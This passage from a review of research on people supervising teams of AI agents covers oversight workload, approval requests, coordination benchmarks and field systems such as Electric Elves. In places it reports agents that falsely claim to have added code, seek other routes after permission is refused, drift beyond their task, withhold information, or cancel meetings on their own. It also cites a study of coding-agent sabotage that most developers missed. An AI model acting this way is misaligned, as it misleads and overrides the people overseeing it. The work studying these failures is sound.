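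Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found and fixed the hidden error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. If agents worked for 30 minutes between interventions, the basic formula would allow one supervisor to manage three agents at 10.8 minutes per intervention and six at 5.8 minutes. A supervisor could therefore appear to manage twice as many agents by checking their work less carefully. The experiment does not show that more time alone would have revealed the errors, since the longer average includes time spent fixing them.

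Visible failures made people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden errors in tasks straight after a visible failure. When a task with correct code came in between, they caught only 1 of 11. These samples are small, but they suggest that a supervisor may be least alert after a run of good work.

### Supervising several coding agents

In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied people supervising several agents at once. They first interviewed 14 experienced developers, who most often ran three sessions at a time. Some had returned to a session to find the agent had been waiting for an answer, much like the unnoticed aircraft in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment.

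The team then built a tool that shows which tasks depend on each other, keeps a record of each session and highlights agents that need attention. Sixteen developers, most of them fairly new to running agents in parallel, worked on one set of six tasks with the tool and another without it. They had 20 minutes for each set.

| Measure | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Largest number of agents used at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
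| Tasks completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help, out of 7 | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling in control, out of 7 | 3.94 | 4.31 |

Participants felt more in control and thought their interventions redirected the agents better, but neither improvement was statistically significant. The experiment shows that a better display helps people keep more agents busy. Participants did not have to review the code, so it does not show that the display helps people find more mistakes.

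It is not practical for one person to read everything that several agents write. Long and colleagues cite estimates that a coding agent produces 34 to 47 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, while an adult reads about five. A supervisor of four agents could therefore read only about 3% of their output as it appeared. Warnings from a monitor may not be enough either. Long and colleagues also cite an experiment with more than 100 developers, in which 94% failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent. When a monitor explicitly warned them, 56% still accepted the malicious code.

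The amount of human review needed also depends on the agents, even when they are about equally accurate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,488 US workers for *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*. According to The Decoder, workers whose jobs required a lot of AI oversight reported 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. Self-reported productivity was highest among people using three AI tools and lower among those using more. The survey cannot show that oversight caused the fatigue. It also does not establish a limit of three agents, because one tool may run many agents.

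### Requests for approval

Many agents ask for permission before they act, which gives the supervisor a chance to stop them but also creates more interruptions. In a study of 16 people for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), three said they read such requests carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to make the requests go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request did not make clear what the action would do.

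Approval can also miss plan drift. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that used only the files they were allowed to use but did more than they were asked. Agents may also look for another way to do something after a supervisor refuses permission. This is useful if the supervisor objected only to the method, but not if they objected to the action itself, so the supervisor needs to say which they are refusing.

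One remedy is to let agents act freely inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits the damage they can do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that sandboxing reduced permission requests from its coding agent by 84%. At that rate, ten agents that would have made 500 requests between them would make 80. Some products instead ask the user to approve a whole plan, as in Playbook. Both methods give the supervisor more time for each decision, but a sandbox enforces only the limits built into it, and an approved plan still requires checking that the agent follows it.

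### Deciding when to ask

Agents also compete for the supervisor's attention when they need information. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that can each search for a missing detail, ask a shared supervisor, or continue with other work. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the answer is in the agent's records, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there. The first search has a 30% chance of success, but the chance falls to 21% after one failure and 14% after two, so asking soon becomes more worthwhile than searching again.

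An agent with other work may do better to ask its supervisor early. If the supervisor usually takes 20 minutes to answer and the agent has 20 minutes of other work, it loses no time by asking immediately. If it asks only after finishing that work, it has to wait. But its question may delay another agent that has nothing else to do. Wang and colleagues proved that no rule that ranks each agent's question separately is always best.

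Their own method considers how each pair of agents would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, it reduced the combined penalty for delays, searches and interruptions by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three simpler rules. It also had the lowest average penalty in a test with language-model agents. In that test, a script that always answered correctly stood in for the supervisor, so the improvement might be smaller with a person who was tired or had lost track of the task.

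Agents need less help from their supervisor if they can check their own work. *Physics Is All You Need?* (2026) describes a physicist who supervised parallel agent sessions developing scientific software. The agents could compare their results with those of an established program. Of 15 recorded problems, they solved ten this way without help, and the physicist's knowledge helped them solve two more faster. The other three required the physicist's judgment. In one of these, the physicist rejected a patch that adjusted the program's calibration. Most supervisors don't have a trusted program that already produces the right answers, so their agents would probably need help more often.

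## Controlled trials and failure analyses of language-model teams

A supervisor has less to do if agents can coordinate and correct each other without help. Since 2025, researchers have tested how well language-model agents do this, usually by giving the same work to one agent and to a team. As in the early simulations, no human supervised the teams, so any lessons for supervisors are inferences from how teams succeed or fail on their own.

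### When a team does better than one agent

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared one agent with four kinds of team, usually with three working agents:

- **Independent:** the agents work separately, and the system joins their answers without comparing them.
- **Decentralized:** the agents debate as equals, as in a lateral organization.
- **Central:** an extra agent, the orchestrator, divides the task, checks the results and combines them.
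- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs the agents, which can also send each other some messages.

Every arrangement had the same instructions, tools and total computing budget, so an agent in a team could do less work than an agent on its own. The team tested nine models on six benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. The strongest models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table gives one agent's average success rate on five of the benchmarks, and the relative change with each kind of team:

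| Task | One agent | Independent | Decentralized | Central |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +75% | +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +9% | 0% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | +6% | −1% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −15% | −5% | −3% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −42% | −50% |

The average change across all benchmarks and teams was −0.3%. Financial questions suited teams because one agent could read regulatory news while another studied company filings. In the crafting tasks, each step depended on the one before. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the item in three turns, but an orchestrator turned this into three assignments, two of which were unnecessary. These results fit Durfee's condition that dividing a problem brings a large gain only if solving one part does not affect the others.

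The most reliable pattern was that teams seldom helped once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, treats this threshold as a practical rule for choosing an arrangement, not a universal principle. Three later models, tested only on web research, fit the pattern. The best team raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 45% to 48%, but raised Gemini 3 Pro's from 36% to 50%.

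The smaller differences in the table are uncertain because each combination of model and team attempted only 20 of the software tasks. A single score could be wrong by about 20 percentage points.

### Two agents changing the same code

Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CooperBench*, tested agents on work whose parts affect each other. In each of 652 tasks, two agents each had to add a different feature to the same software. The features were compatible but usually required changes to the same code. Each agent worked on its own copy and could message the other at any time. The experimenters then merged the changes and ran the tests for both features. For comparison, they also had a single agent add both features.

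Pairs of agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent. Newer models have since replaced both, but the gap persisted in later tests. *Relic* (2026) includes a comparison on 47 of the tasks, using Claude Opus 4.6. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, created 155 new tasks and tested Claude Opus 4.8 and three open-weight models (trained models published for others to run).

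The new tasks are either "complementary" or "contradictory." In complementary tasks, the agents' changes have to fit together. They would not fit if, for example, one agent wrote a function that returns a list while the other wrote code that expects a dictionary. In contradictory tasks, both agents need to change the same code in ways that clash, but one solution can satisfy both requests. For example, one agent might make a sorting command ignore capitalization while the other makes it sort in descending order.

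| Test | Model | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Relic*, 47 CooperBench tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% | 28% |
| Mediratta and colleagues, complementary | Claude Opus 4.8 | 86% | 57% |
| Mediratta and colleagues, contradictory | Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 16% |

The two agents in the last two rows did not know about each other, because these tasks represent separate developers who each give an agent a request. Each agent generally passed the tests for its own request, so a supervisor who checked each agent separately would have found little wrong. Telling the agents about each other made no significant difference, and a message channel recovered only a small part of the loss. Agents that took turns on one copy of the code succeeded about half the time. Taking turns also removed the oscillation in the traffic-light example, but with 100 agents, each would have to wait for 99 others.

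Better organization can close the gap between a pair of agents and a single agent using the same model. On the 47 tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, a pair organized by the Relic system succeeded 28 times, compared with 13 for an ordinary pair and 26 for one agent. The Relic pair had no fixed leader, and each member was responsible for one feature. The difference between 28 and 26 is too small to show that the Relic pair was better than one agent, but the pair avoided the usual drop in success from splitting work between two agents.

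In a small CooperBench experiment with 46 tasks, each added agent cut the success rate by about a third, from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

### What the messages achieved

The CooperBench agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages. The messages significantly reduced conflicts when the experimenters merged the code, but did not significantly improve the success rate. Pairs in which an agent sent a plan in its first turn had conflicts in 29.4% of cases, compared with 51.5% for other pairs. Successful pairs also mentioned specific files and line numbers more often.

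Khatua and colleagues explain that the agents were better at agreeing on where each would edit than on what the code should do. In one case, two agents divided the lines correctly but never discussed the values their code should use, and the combined program failed. This would count as an incomplete recipe in SharedPlans theory. A supervisor who saw only that the merge had gone smoothly would have missed the problem.

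Late messages are also a problem again. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a coding agent works in seconds, so it has often written the conflicting code before a warning arrives. The paper proposes scheduling the work in advance and giving each agent a defined part of the code. This helps only if the parts are defined accurately and the agents keep to them.

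Teams also use up their budgets faster as they grow. Kim and colleagues counted turns, each consisting of some reasoning and a response:

| Arrangement | Turns per task | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 7.2 | 46.6% |
| Independent | 11.4 | 37.0% |
| Decentralized | 26.1 | 47.7% |
| Central | 27.7 | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 45.2% |

The communicating teams all sent about 11 messages per task, but the hybrid teams needed many more turns and did no better. The team fitted a formula for the number of turns with n agents:

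T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724.

It gives about 24 turns for three agents, 69 for six and 157 for ten. With a fixed budget, each agent then has little left for its own reasoning. The best team size still depends on the work. In the web-development tasks of *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents, although total use kept rising as the team grew.

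### How errors spread

Kim and colleagues report error-amplification factors of 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralized, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for central. These factors estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the agents' records, and not how much more often a team fails than a single agent. By the averages in the table above, independent teams failed 63% of tasks and single agents failed 53%, a failure rate about 1.2 times as high. Central teams failed about as often as single agents.

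Checking seems to catch some errors. Independent teams left out facts they had already established at a rate of 24.1%, compared with 11.2% for decentralized teams and 8.3% for central teams. But added channels create more chances for misunderstanding. Coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, occurred at a rate of 1.8% in central teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams.

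Agents can also make an error look more certain as they pass it on. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes cases from teams that estimated probabilities. In one, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier ones had found real evidence. In another, agents criticized each other's estimates until a correct minority view disappeared. These individual cases don't show how often this happens, but they resemble what happened with the simulated aircraft, which could become more confident by counting one report twice.

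The early researchers could also assume that agents would share useful information. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight language models in a task where they were told to maximize the group's revenue and lost nothing by sharing. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by it. Small rewards for sharing helped these models, and explicit protocols roughly doubled the performance of models that lacked the skill to cooperate. Before choosing a remedy, a supervisor therefore needs to know whether a team's agents are withholding information or are unable to cooperate effectively.

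### Classifying the failures

To find out why teams fail, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied the records of teams built with seven software frameworks. They developed a list of failure types from a close reading of 150 records and used it to label more than 1,600. The list has 14 types in three categories:

- **System design:** for example, an agent disobeys the task specification, repeats a step or loses part of the conversation.
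- **Misalignment between agents:** for example, an agent ignores another's input or fails to ask for clarification.
- **Task verification:** for example, no agent checks the result adequately.

The researchers measured how consistently people applied the list with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If annotators agree on a proportion pₒ of labels and would agree on pₑ by chance, then

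κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ).

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Kim and colleagues cite a kappa of 0.88 for the taxonomy, which is high. A language model then did most of the labeling. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) reports that the model matched the experts with 94% accuracy and a kappa of 0.77. At those values, chance alone would have produced about 74% agreement, probably because most failure types are absent from most records. The 94% is therefore less impressive than it looks, though the labels are still useful.

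The models in the study, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3, are now several generations old, so the categories are a better guide to current teams than the frequencies. Comparing frequencies across teams can also mislead, because some failures, such as ignoring another agent's messages, cannot occur when agents never communicate. Kim and colleagues recorded no coordination failures in independent teams, even though those teams had the lowest success rate.

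The original list also assumes that agents share a workspace and an orchestrator. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) adds failures that arise when each agent keeps private information and may work for a different person. An agent may never discover that another has the ability it needs, or the scope of a task may change as one agent delegates it to another. Scope could also change in the contract net, where a manager could relax a requirement without telling the supervisor.

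### Old failures in new teams

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed CooperBench runs by hand to find the underlying causes. Their findings closely match problems from the early simulations:

- **Wrong beliefs about a teammate's plan** caused 42% of the failures. In one run, each agent clearly announced what it would change, but one then worked as if the other's code would not exist.
- **Broken commitments** caused 32%. One agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had done so. The merged code contained no such check.
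- **Poor communication** caused the other 26%. One agent asked which of two approaches its teammate preferred, got no answer, and carried on with an assumption that might not match its teammate's.

Duplicated work was a common symptom. Like two monitoring agents analyzing the same area, two coding agents would build the same function, and one would overwrite details of the other's version.

The broken commitments differ from those in GPGP. A GPGP agent dropped a promise to gain something more valuable and then told its teammate. The coding agent instead reported success, so its teammate relied on work that didn't exist. Requiring agents to report when they finish would not have prevented this. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents send something their teammates can check, such as the changed lines of code, and test the combined program before declaring it safe. A supervisor could ask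 for the same evidence.

Claude Opus 4.8 and the open-weight models had similar difficulties in Mediratta and colleagues' tests. They usually discussed the right subjects, but sometimes read messages late or not at all, or agreed on a design and then did not follow it. Agents also fail to check their assumptions in other kinds of work. The most common failure theme listed in *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) was moving through a shared space without first confirming its layout.

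### How much procedure to give the agents

One possible remedy is to give language-model agents the coordination procedures that earlier researchers developed. Rachmut, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Symbolic Guidance for LLM Agents in Distributed Multiagent Coordination*, tested this with 16 agents that could exchange messages only with their neighbors in a network. The agents had three problems to solve:

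- In coloring, each agent chooses a color that none of its neighbors has.
- In matching, agents pair up with neighbors until no more pairs are possible.
- In vertex cover, the team selects enough agents that every link has at least one selected agent, without selecting any unnecessarily.

Some agents received only the problem. Others also received part or all of a standard procedure for solving it, either described in words or written as pseudocode, an outline of a program. The number of message rounds stayed the same. The table shows the typical number of errors with Gemini 2.5 Flash, converted from the study's logarithmic scores:

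| Guidance | Coloring | Matching | Vertex cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 1.3 | 3.8 |
| Supporting steps, in words | 0.9 | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| Supporting steps, in pseudocode | 0.6 | 1.1 | 4.4 |
| Main procedure only | 1.4 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| Everything, in pseudocode | 1.1 | 3.5 | 5.6 |

Describing the supporting steps in words helped in all three problems, though only slightly in matching. Giving the agents the whole procedure worsened their results on matching and vertex cover. The results differed for the two smaller models. Llama 3.1 8B generally did better with any guidance, while Qwen 2.5 7B mostly did about the same with or without it. All three models are weaker than current ones, which may follow long procedures more reliably.

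An ordinary program that followed the full procedure made no errors on these problems. If a reliable procedure exists, a supervisor may get better results by having a program run it than by asking agents to imitate it. The choice is less clear when a good answer depends on the whole network. On harder versions of the problems, the researchers also tried a procedure that searches the whole network systematically. The program could not always finish within the allowed rounds, and some Gemini teams did better. Giving teams the full pseudocode for this search produced the best results in vertex cover, but two of the four kinds of guidance made coloring worse. More detailed instructions do not necessarily give a supervisor more control, so supervisors need to test them on the actual task and model.

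### Who chooses what an agent reads

Language-model teams face a problem that early blackboard systems largely avoided. The programs that read those blackboards could scan them with little effort, but everything a language model reads uses tokens and competes for its attention. In a debate, each agent receives what all the others write. With an orchestrator, one agent has to read everyone's results. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination*, instead let each agent choose what to read from a shared store. Their system, ScaleMAS, gives agents three operations:

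1. **Publish.** An agent adds a message that describes a piece of completed work and lists the earlier messages or sources it used. The system rejects the message if a reference doesn't exist or the agent has not explained what it contributed.
2. **Search.** An agent describes what it needs and receives at most eight messages. The system ranks them by how well they match the request and how often later messages cite them.
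3. **Visit.** An agent opens particular messages, for example to check the sources of a claim.

Each message has a citation weight s that starts at 0. A new citation changes it to s + 0.3(1 − s), so two citations in quick succession raise it to 0.3 and then 0.51. The weight also shrinks by 2% at every step, so a message that agents stop citing gradually moves down the ranking.

With the small model Qwen3.5-9B, increasing the team from 1 agent to 16 raised the web research score from 38.1% to 65.3%. Enlarging debating teams from 2 agents to 16 brought no lasting improvement. Their scores stayed between 28% and 32% while token use rose from 5.6 million to 48.5 million per question. When the task was to find contradictions planted in software manuals, ScaleMAS kept improving up to 128 agents, which found 50.9% of the contradictions. With Claude-5-Sonnet and a larger set of manuals, going from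 one agent to eight raised the score from 10.6% to 57.5%.

These scores overstate what a supervisor would gain. On web research, a team succeeded if any of its agents gave the right answer, so a larger team had more chances. If ten agents worked separately and each had a 10% chance of being right, at least one would be right 65% of the time, but the supervisor would still have to find out which one. The contradiction task did not penalize false reports.

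Comparing teams of the same size is a fairer test. Four agents working separately scored 38.0% on web research. Giving each agent a private store raised the score to 46.8%, and letting them read each other's messages raised it to 55.1%, so about half of the improvement came from sharing messages.

The shared store also made the team less dependent on any one agent. Adding an agent that always failed did little harm, because it published nothing and the others carried on. A team with an orchestrator lost more than half its score when each agent had a 20% chance of missing any given step. But an agent that publishes convincing mistakes could do more damage than one that stops working. Other agents cited messages that named the correct source documents about twice as often as messages that named other documents, so citations were a useful but imperfect sign of quality. A mistake that several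 agents cited would also become easier for the rest to find.

The references may be as useful to a supervisor as the scores, because they let the supervisor trace a final answer back through the work it used. This is difficult when agents have exchanged hundreds of private messages. None of the experiments tested whether a person could trace an answer quickly enough to correct a team.

### What the benchmarks leave out

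Most of these tasks were short. CooperBench limited each agent to 100 actions. ScaleMAS limited each run to 400 steps and discarded the shared store when the run ended. Agents had little time to drift from their tasks, and teams never had to deal with week-old plans.

The goals also stayed the same throughout each task. In real work, a client may change a requirement after several agents have begun to rely on it. The goal-drift tests on stock-trading agents did change the goal, but only for agents working alone.

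These trials also didn't include a person who could answer questions, refuse an action or correct a misunderstanding. A supervisor might have prevented some of the failures, for example by answering the coding agent's unanswered question, or might have missed them because both agents were reporting success.

The scores also measure only the result, not whether the agents respected a supervisor's limits on how to reach it. If an agent rewrote a file it was supposed to leave alone and the program still passed its tests, the task would count as a success on CooperBench. To measure plan drift, experimenters would have to state such limits in advance, change some of them during the run, and record which agents still followed the old ones.

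## Reports from agent teams in real use

Outside benchmarks, agent teams may run for months. The people they serve change plans, miss messages and sometimes find that an agent has already acted on their behalf. The builders of two older field systems published their failures as well as their results. Accounts of current language-model teams come mostly from the companies that built them.

### Office assistants that moved meetings

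From June to December 2000, a research group at the University of Southern California left much of its scheduling to a team of agents called Electric Elves (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011, *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*). Each of the ten users had a personal agent that ran day and night. It could report that its user was running late, reschedule a meeting, bid for a speaking slot, order lunch and post its user's location on a web page. The agents coordinated through STEAM, a set of teamwork rules that Tambe had developed for simulated helicopters. When one agent moved a meeting, it notified the other agents, which then notified their users.

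Each person directed only their own agent, but a rescheduled meeting affected everyone who planned to attend. In the first version, an agent learned from examples when to ask its user and when to act alone. It recorded roughly a dozen facts about each situation, the action its user preferred, and whether the user wanted it to make such decisions alone in future.

An agent that had learned to ask would wait indefinitely for a reply, even while the other people sat in the meeting room. The builders therefore added a time limit. If the user did not answer within five minutes, the agent made the decision itself. This helped, but when the system began to run around the clock, it made some serious mistakes:

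- One agent generalized too far from earlier examples and cancelled its user's meeting with the division director.
- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting after its user failed to answer in time.
- A third delayed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- A fourth volunteered its user for a presentation that the user did not want to give.

The time limit contributed to the second and fourth errors because it made agents act when they did not know enough to act well. The repeated delays happened because the agent was correctly applying a rule it had learned. Each delay was small, but 50 of them add up to more than four hours. A deviation threshold can miss small steps like these.

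### Buying time for a decision

The builders replaced the fixed time limit with a "transfer-of-control strategy", a planned sequence of steps for reaching a decision. An agent can ask its user, take the decision back, or buy time by changing the team's arrangements, for example by delaying the meeting. With H for asking the user, A for the agent deciding and D for changing the arrangements, the old rule was H(5)A. Under the strategy HDHA, the agent asks the user, delays the meeting, asks again, and only then decides.

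To compare strategies, Scerri and colleagues subtract the cost of waiting from the quality of the decision. Let EQ(t) be the expected quality of a decision at time t by whoever then has control, W(t) the cost to the team of having waited that long, and P(t) the probability density of an answer at that time. The expected value of a strategy is

∫ P(t) × [EQ(t) − W(t)] dt,

adjusted for the price of any delay and the waiting costs it saves.

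An invented example shows why a delay can be worthwhile. Suppose the user's own decision is worth 100 units, and the user has a 50% chance of answering within 5 minutes and an 80% chance within 20. Waiting costs the team 10 units for 5 minutes and 80 units for 20, because people are sitting in the meeting room. Announcing a delay costs 15 units but lets them do other work, so a 20-minute wait then costs only 10. The agent's decision is worth 20 on average for a routine meeting and −200 for an important one, which it might wrongly cancel. If the team pays the full waiting cost even when the user answers early, the expected values are:

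| Strategy | Routine meeting | Important meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Agent decides immediately | 20 | −200 |
| Ask, wait 5 minutes, then agent decides | 50 | −60 |
| Ask, wait 20 minutes, then agent decides | 4 | −40 |
| Announce a delay, ask, wait 20 minutes, then agent decides | 59 | 15 |

The five-minute rule works fairly well for the routine meeting but badly for the important one. Announcing a delay is best in both cases because it causes little disruption and gives the user more time to answer.

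The benefit of a delay depends on the situation. For a small meeting whose user was in the office, Scerri and colleagues' model gave a value of 14.8 if the agent decided alone and −277 if it asked the user and waited indefinitely. Asking first and then deciding was worth 41.9. Adding a delay raised this only to 42.05, so most of the gain in that case came from letting the agent take the decision back.

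The new agents planned several steps ahead using a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of choices with uncertain results. One long delay now scored better than many short ones. A wrong cancellation carried a large penalty, so agents asked before cancelling anything.

Users also wanted some firm limits. They could forbid an agent to move meetings to lunchtime, for example, or require it to ask in certain situations. Unlike a coordinator's instruction in partial global planning, a user's prohibition was absolute. The agents also had to avoid earlier steps that might lead to a forbidden situation.

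### Seven months of use

The agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. Most users had about half of their meetings delayed or cancelled, and for most users the agents made at least half of those changes without asking, though people still stepped in often. The group also used auctions to choose speakers for seven research presentations. The agents chose the speaker for five, and people chose for the other two because of unusual circumstances, such as a first-time visitor.

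The builders found that three lines of code could replace the elaborate planning program for auctions. The code gave the group's leader a chance to decide and then let the agent choose. In tests on records of three auctions, it closed the bidding within hours of when the original program had. The simple rule was enough because the auctions were much alike, whereas the harm done by waiting for a decision about a meeting varied widely.

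After the redesign, the agents did not repeat any of the four serious errors. Their remaining mistakes were usually minor, such as asking a user a few minutes earlier than necessary. But the record has no comparison group, and Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe were users of the system they had built. They may have been more patient with it than other office workers, and better able to work out why an agent had done something.

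The agents also changed how people behaved. Some users arrived a minute or two early in case their agents decided they were late and delayed the meeting. Others disliked having their location monitored and posted. Tambe, Bowring and colleagues (2008) recall in *Electric Elves* that they designed the project to study coordination among agents, but unexpected questions about autonomy, privacy and office manners also became important. A supervisor who judged the team only by how smoothly meetings ran would have missed these problems.

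### Disaster exercises with a human strategy

The Electric Elves agents asked people about individual decisions as they arose. In field exercises for the DARPA Coordinators program, people instead set a strategy beforehand and agents worked out the details. *Enabling Flexible Human Strategic Guidance for Multi-Agent Planning and Scheduling*, by Maheswaran, Rogers and colleagues, describes exercises that simulated disasters in Rome, New York, and in Herndon, Virginia. Teams earned points by rescuing injured people and repairing gas, power and water facilities. Each team had eight people in the field and two at a base. One team coordinated only by radio, and the other also had tablet computers that ran the agents.

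Independent evaluators designed the scenarios so that people had to work together. Loading a critically injured casualty usually took two people, as did clearing a blocked road. A clinic could not open until the team had repaired all of its utilities and the main stations that supplied them. The teams learned a day in advance the layout, the available points and the range of possible problems, but they discovered the actual damage and injuries only when they reached each site. Surveying a site could also injure a team member or disable a vehicle.

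Users wrote an ordered list of subteams, tasks and constraints for the agents. One entry might assign a medical specialist and a colleague to load two critically injured people each before helping anyone else. Another might assign two repair specialists to do everything at a site except work on the water supply, then switch to rescuing people if less than ten minutes remained. The agents had no information about the reasons for these instructions and used the instructions only to identify tasks and rule out actions.

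For each task, one agent took charge and assigned the people involved. It kept a list of the skills the task still needed, so if a gas specialist found that the repairs needed only one person, the agent could release a colleague to help elsewhere. Maheswaran, Rogers and colleagues' longer paper, *Human-Guided Real-Time Multi-Agent Coordination in Dynamic Uncertain Domains*, explains how the agent chose who would do which repair. It simulated the work many times with random assignments, built several possible plans, and kept the one that left people idle for the least time. This usually took five seconds or less, which mattered because people were waiting at the site for instructions.

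The agent in charge ignored the effects of its choices on other tasks. The design relied on people to resolve any conflicts beforehand, when they divided the work, which made the agents' planning fast. But a mistake in the human strategy could go undetected, because no agent was responsible for checking whether the tasks fitted together.

### What the exercises measured

At Rome, the strategy language treated the whole team as one group and had no way to constrain which skills people used for a task. The team with agents lost two of the three scenarios to the radio team. The builders noticed that the radio team had much more sophisticated strategies, though it could not carry them out as well as the team with agents could, so they added subteams and constraints to the language. At Herndon, the team with agents outperformed the radio team.

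The builders also simulated the Herndon scenarios with a simpler version of their agents, which chose repairs at random and rescued people in order of their deadlines. The full version scored 5.8%, 8.4% and 24.8% higher in the three scenarios. The difference was largest in the scenario that emphasized casualties most, because loading someone in critical condition took two people and the simpler agents left without waiting for the second.

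Further simulations compared the strategy used at Herndon with nine alternatives that varied the numbers of clinics repaired and subteams. The Herndon strategy did significantly better than all of them, mainly because its constraints stopped people from doing work that was not worth the time. Constraints can therefore raise a team's score as well as prevent harm.

This work started from the criticality-sensitive system, which had clearly won the earlier simulated comparison. The system's builders soon concluded that it could not match the strategies people devised for these more natural problems. The earlier scenarios had been too artificial for people to understand, so human planners had had no chance to contribute.

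The exercises are among the few direct tests of people setting a plan for a team to follow with help from agents, but they did not test an important part of supervision, which is revising the plan during a scenario. Users could not easily do this, and the builders named it as the next problem to study. The results also cover only a few scenarios, and the builders helped design the strategies. No team used the same strategy without agents, so the comparison with the radio team cannot show how much of the improvement came from the strategy and how much from the agents.

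### Vehicles out of contact

A supervisor may also have to keep track of agents they cannot reach. *Mixed-Initiative Planning of Networked Vehicle Systems* (Pinto, 2017) describes separate field trials of three ways to plan the work of unmanned vehicles. The detailed planning was done centrally in one, on board the vehicles in another, and partly in each place in the third.

In the central version, three underwater vehicles surveyed a harbor near Porto. An operator marked the areas of interest, and a planner on shore produced a complete plan for each vehicle. The operator could simulate and change the plans before approving them. After the first survey, people examined the sonar images and marked objects for the vehicles to inspect more closely.

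After setting out, the vehicles followed their plans without adapting, so a delay in one task held up all the later ones. They also surfaced after some movements to get a new GPS position, which the planner had not allowed for. These departures from the plan did no harm because the vehicles did not have to meet each other at particular times.

In the onboard version, scientists tracked ocean sunfish using satellite tags. When a fish surfaced, an operator could ask for a survey around it, and a planner on the underwater vehicle would fit the survey into its other work. If the operator gave the vehicle a direct plan instead, the onboard planner stopped issuing commands but kept monitoring the vehicle's situation so that it could resume later.

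The distributed version combined the two in July 2015, when a ship off the Azores sent two underwater vehicles to take measurements around sperm whales. A planner on the ship chose which whale to survey and when, while each vehicle's planner decided how to do its part. People still flew the aircraft used to search for whales, watched the video, and marked each sighting on a shared map.

Reports from the vehicles could reach the ship long after the events they described. If a report arrived an hour after a vehicle had begun a survey, the ship's planner recorded the actual start time and revised earlier decisions only if the report conflicted with them. When an expected report had not arrived, the planner could postpone a step that depended on it rather than proceed as if all was well.

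To help operators follow vehicles that were out of contact, the ship ran a simulated copy of each one. The copies received the same commands as the real vehicles, and any new position report corrected them. Operators could see where each vehicle should be and intervene if they disliked what it was about to do. But between reports, the display showed only expected behavior, so a vehicle that had drifted from its plan would still appear to be on course. The display therefore also needed to show how old the last report was.

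Pinto concludes that central planning works well when communication is good and conditions change little, but that vehicles facing surprises need to adapt on board. Onboard planning alone leaves operators less aware of what the vehicles are doing, and the distributed design was meant to reduce this problem. The trials show that all three designs could work at sea. They don't show which is best, because each trial had a different task and different equipment, and Pinto did not measure how well operators understood what was happening.

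### Anthropic's research agents

In June 2025, the AI company Anthropic described a team of language-model agents that answers research questions. A lead agent plans the work and starts several subagents, which search in parallel and report back. The lead agent then writes the answer, and another agent adds citations. *How Anthropic Built Multi-Agent Deep Research*, by theaiengineer, gives the usual number of subagents as three to five.

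The lead agent saves its plan outside its working context. As Chiao explains in a Chinese version of Anthropic's post, the system cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens, so the agent might otherwise lose the plan partway through a long task. A supervisor could also check the subagents' work against the saved plan. However, the plan is based on the lead agent's interpretation of the request, so it would include any misunderstanding the agent had at the start.

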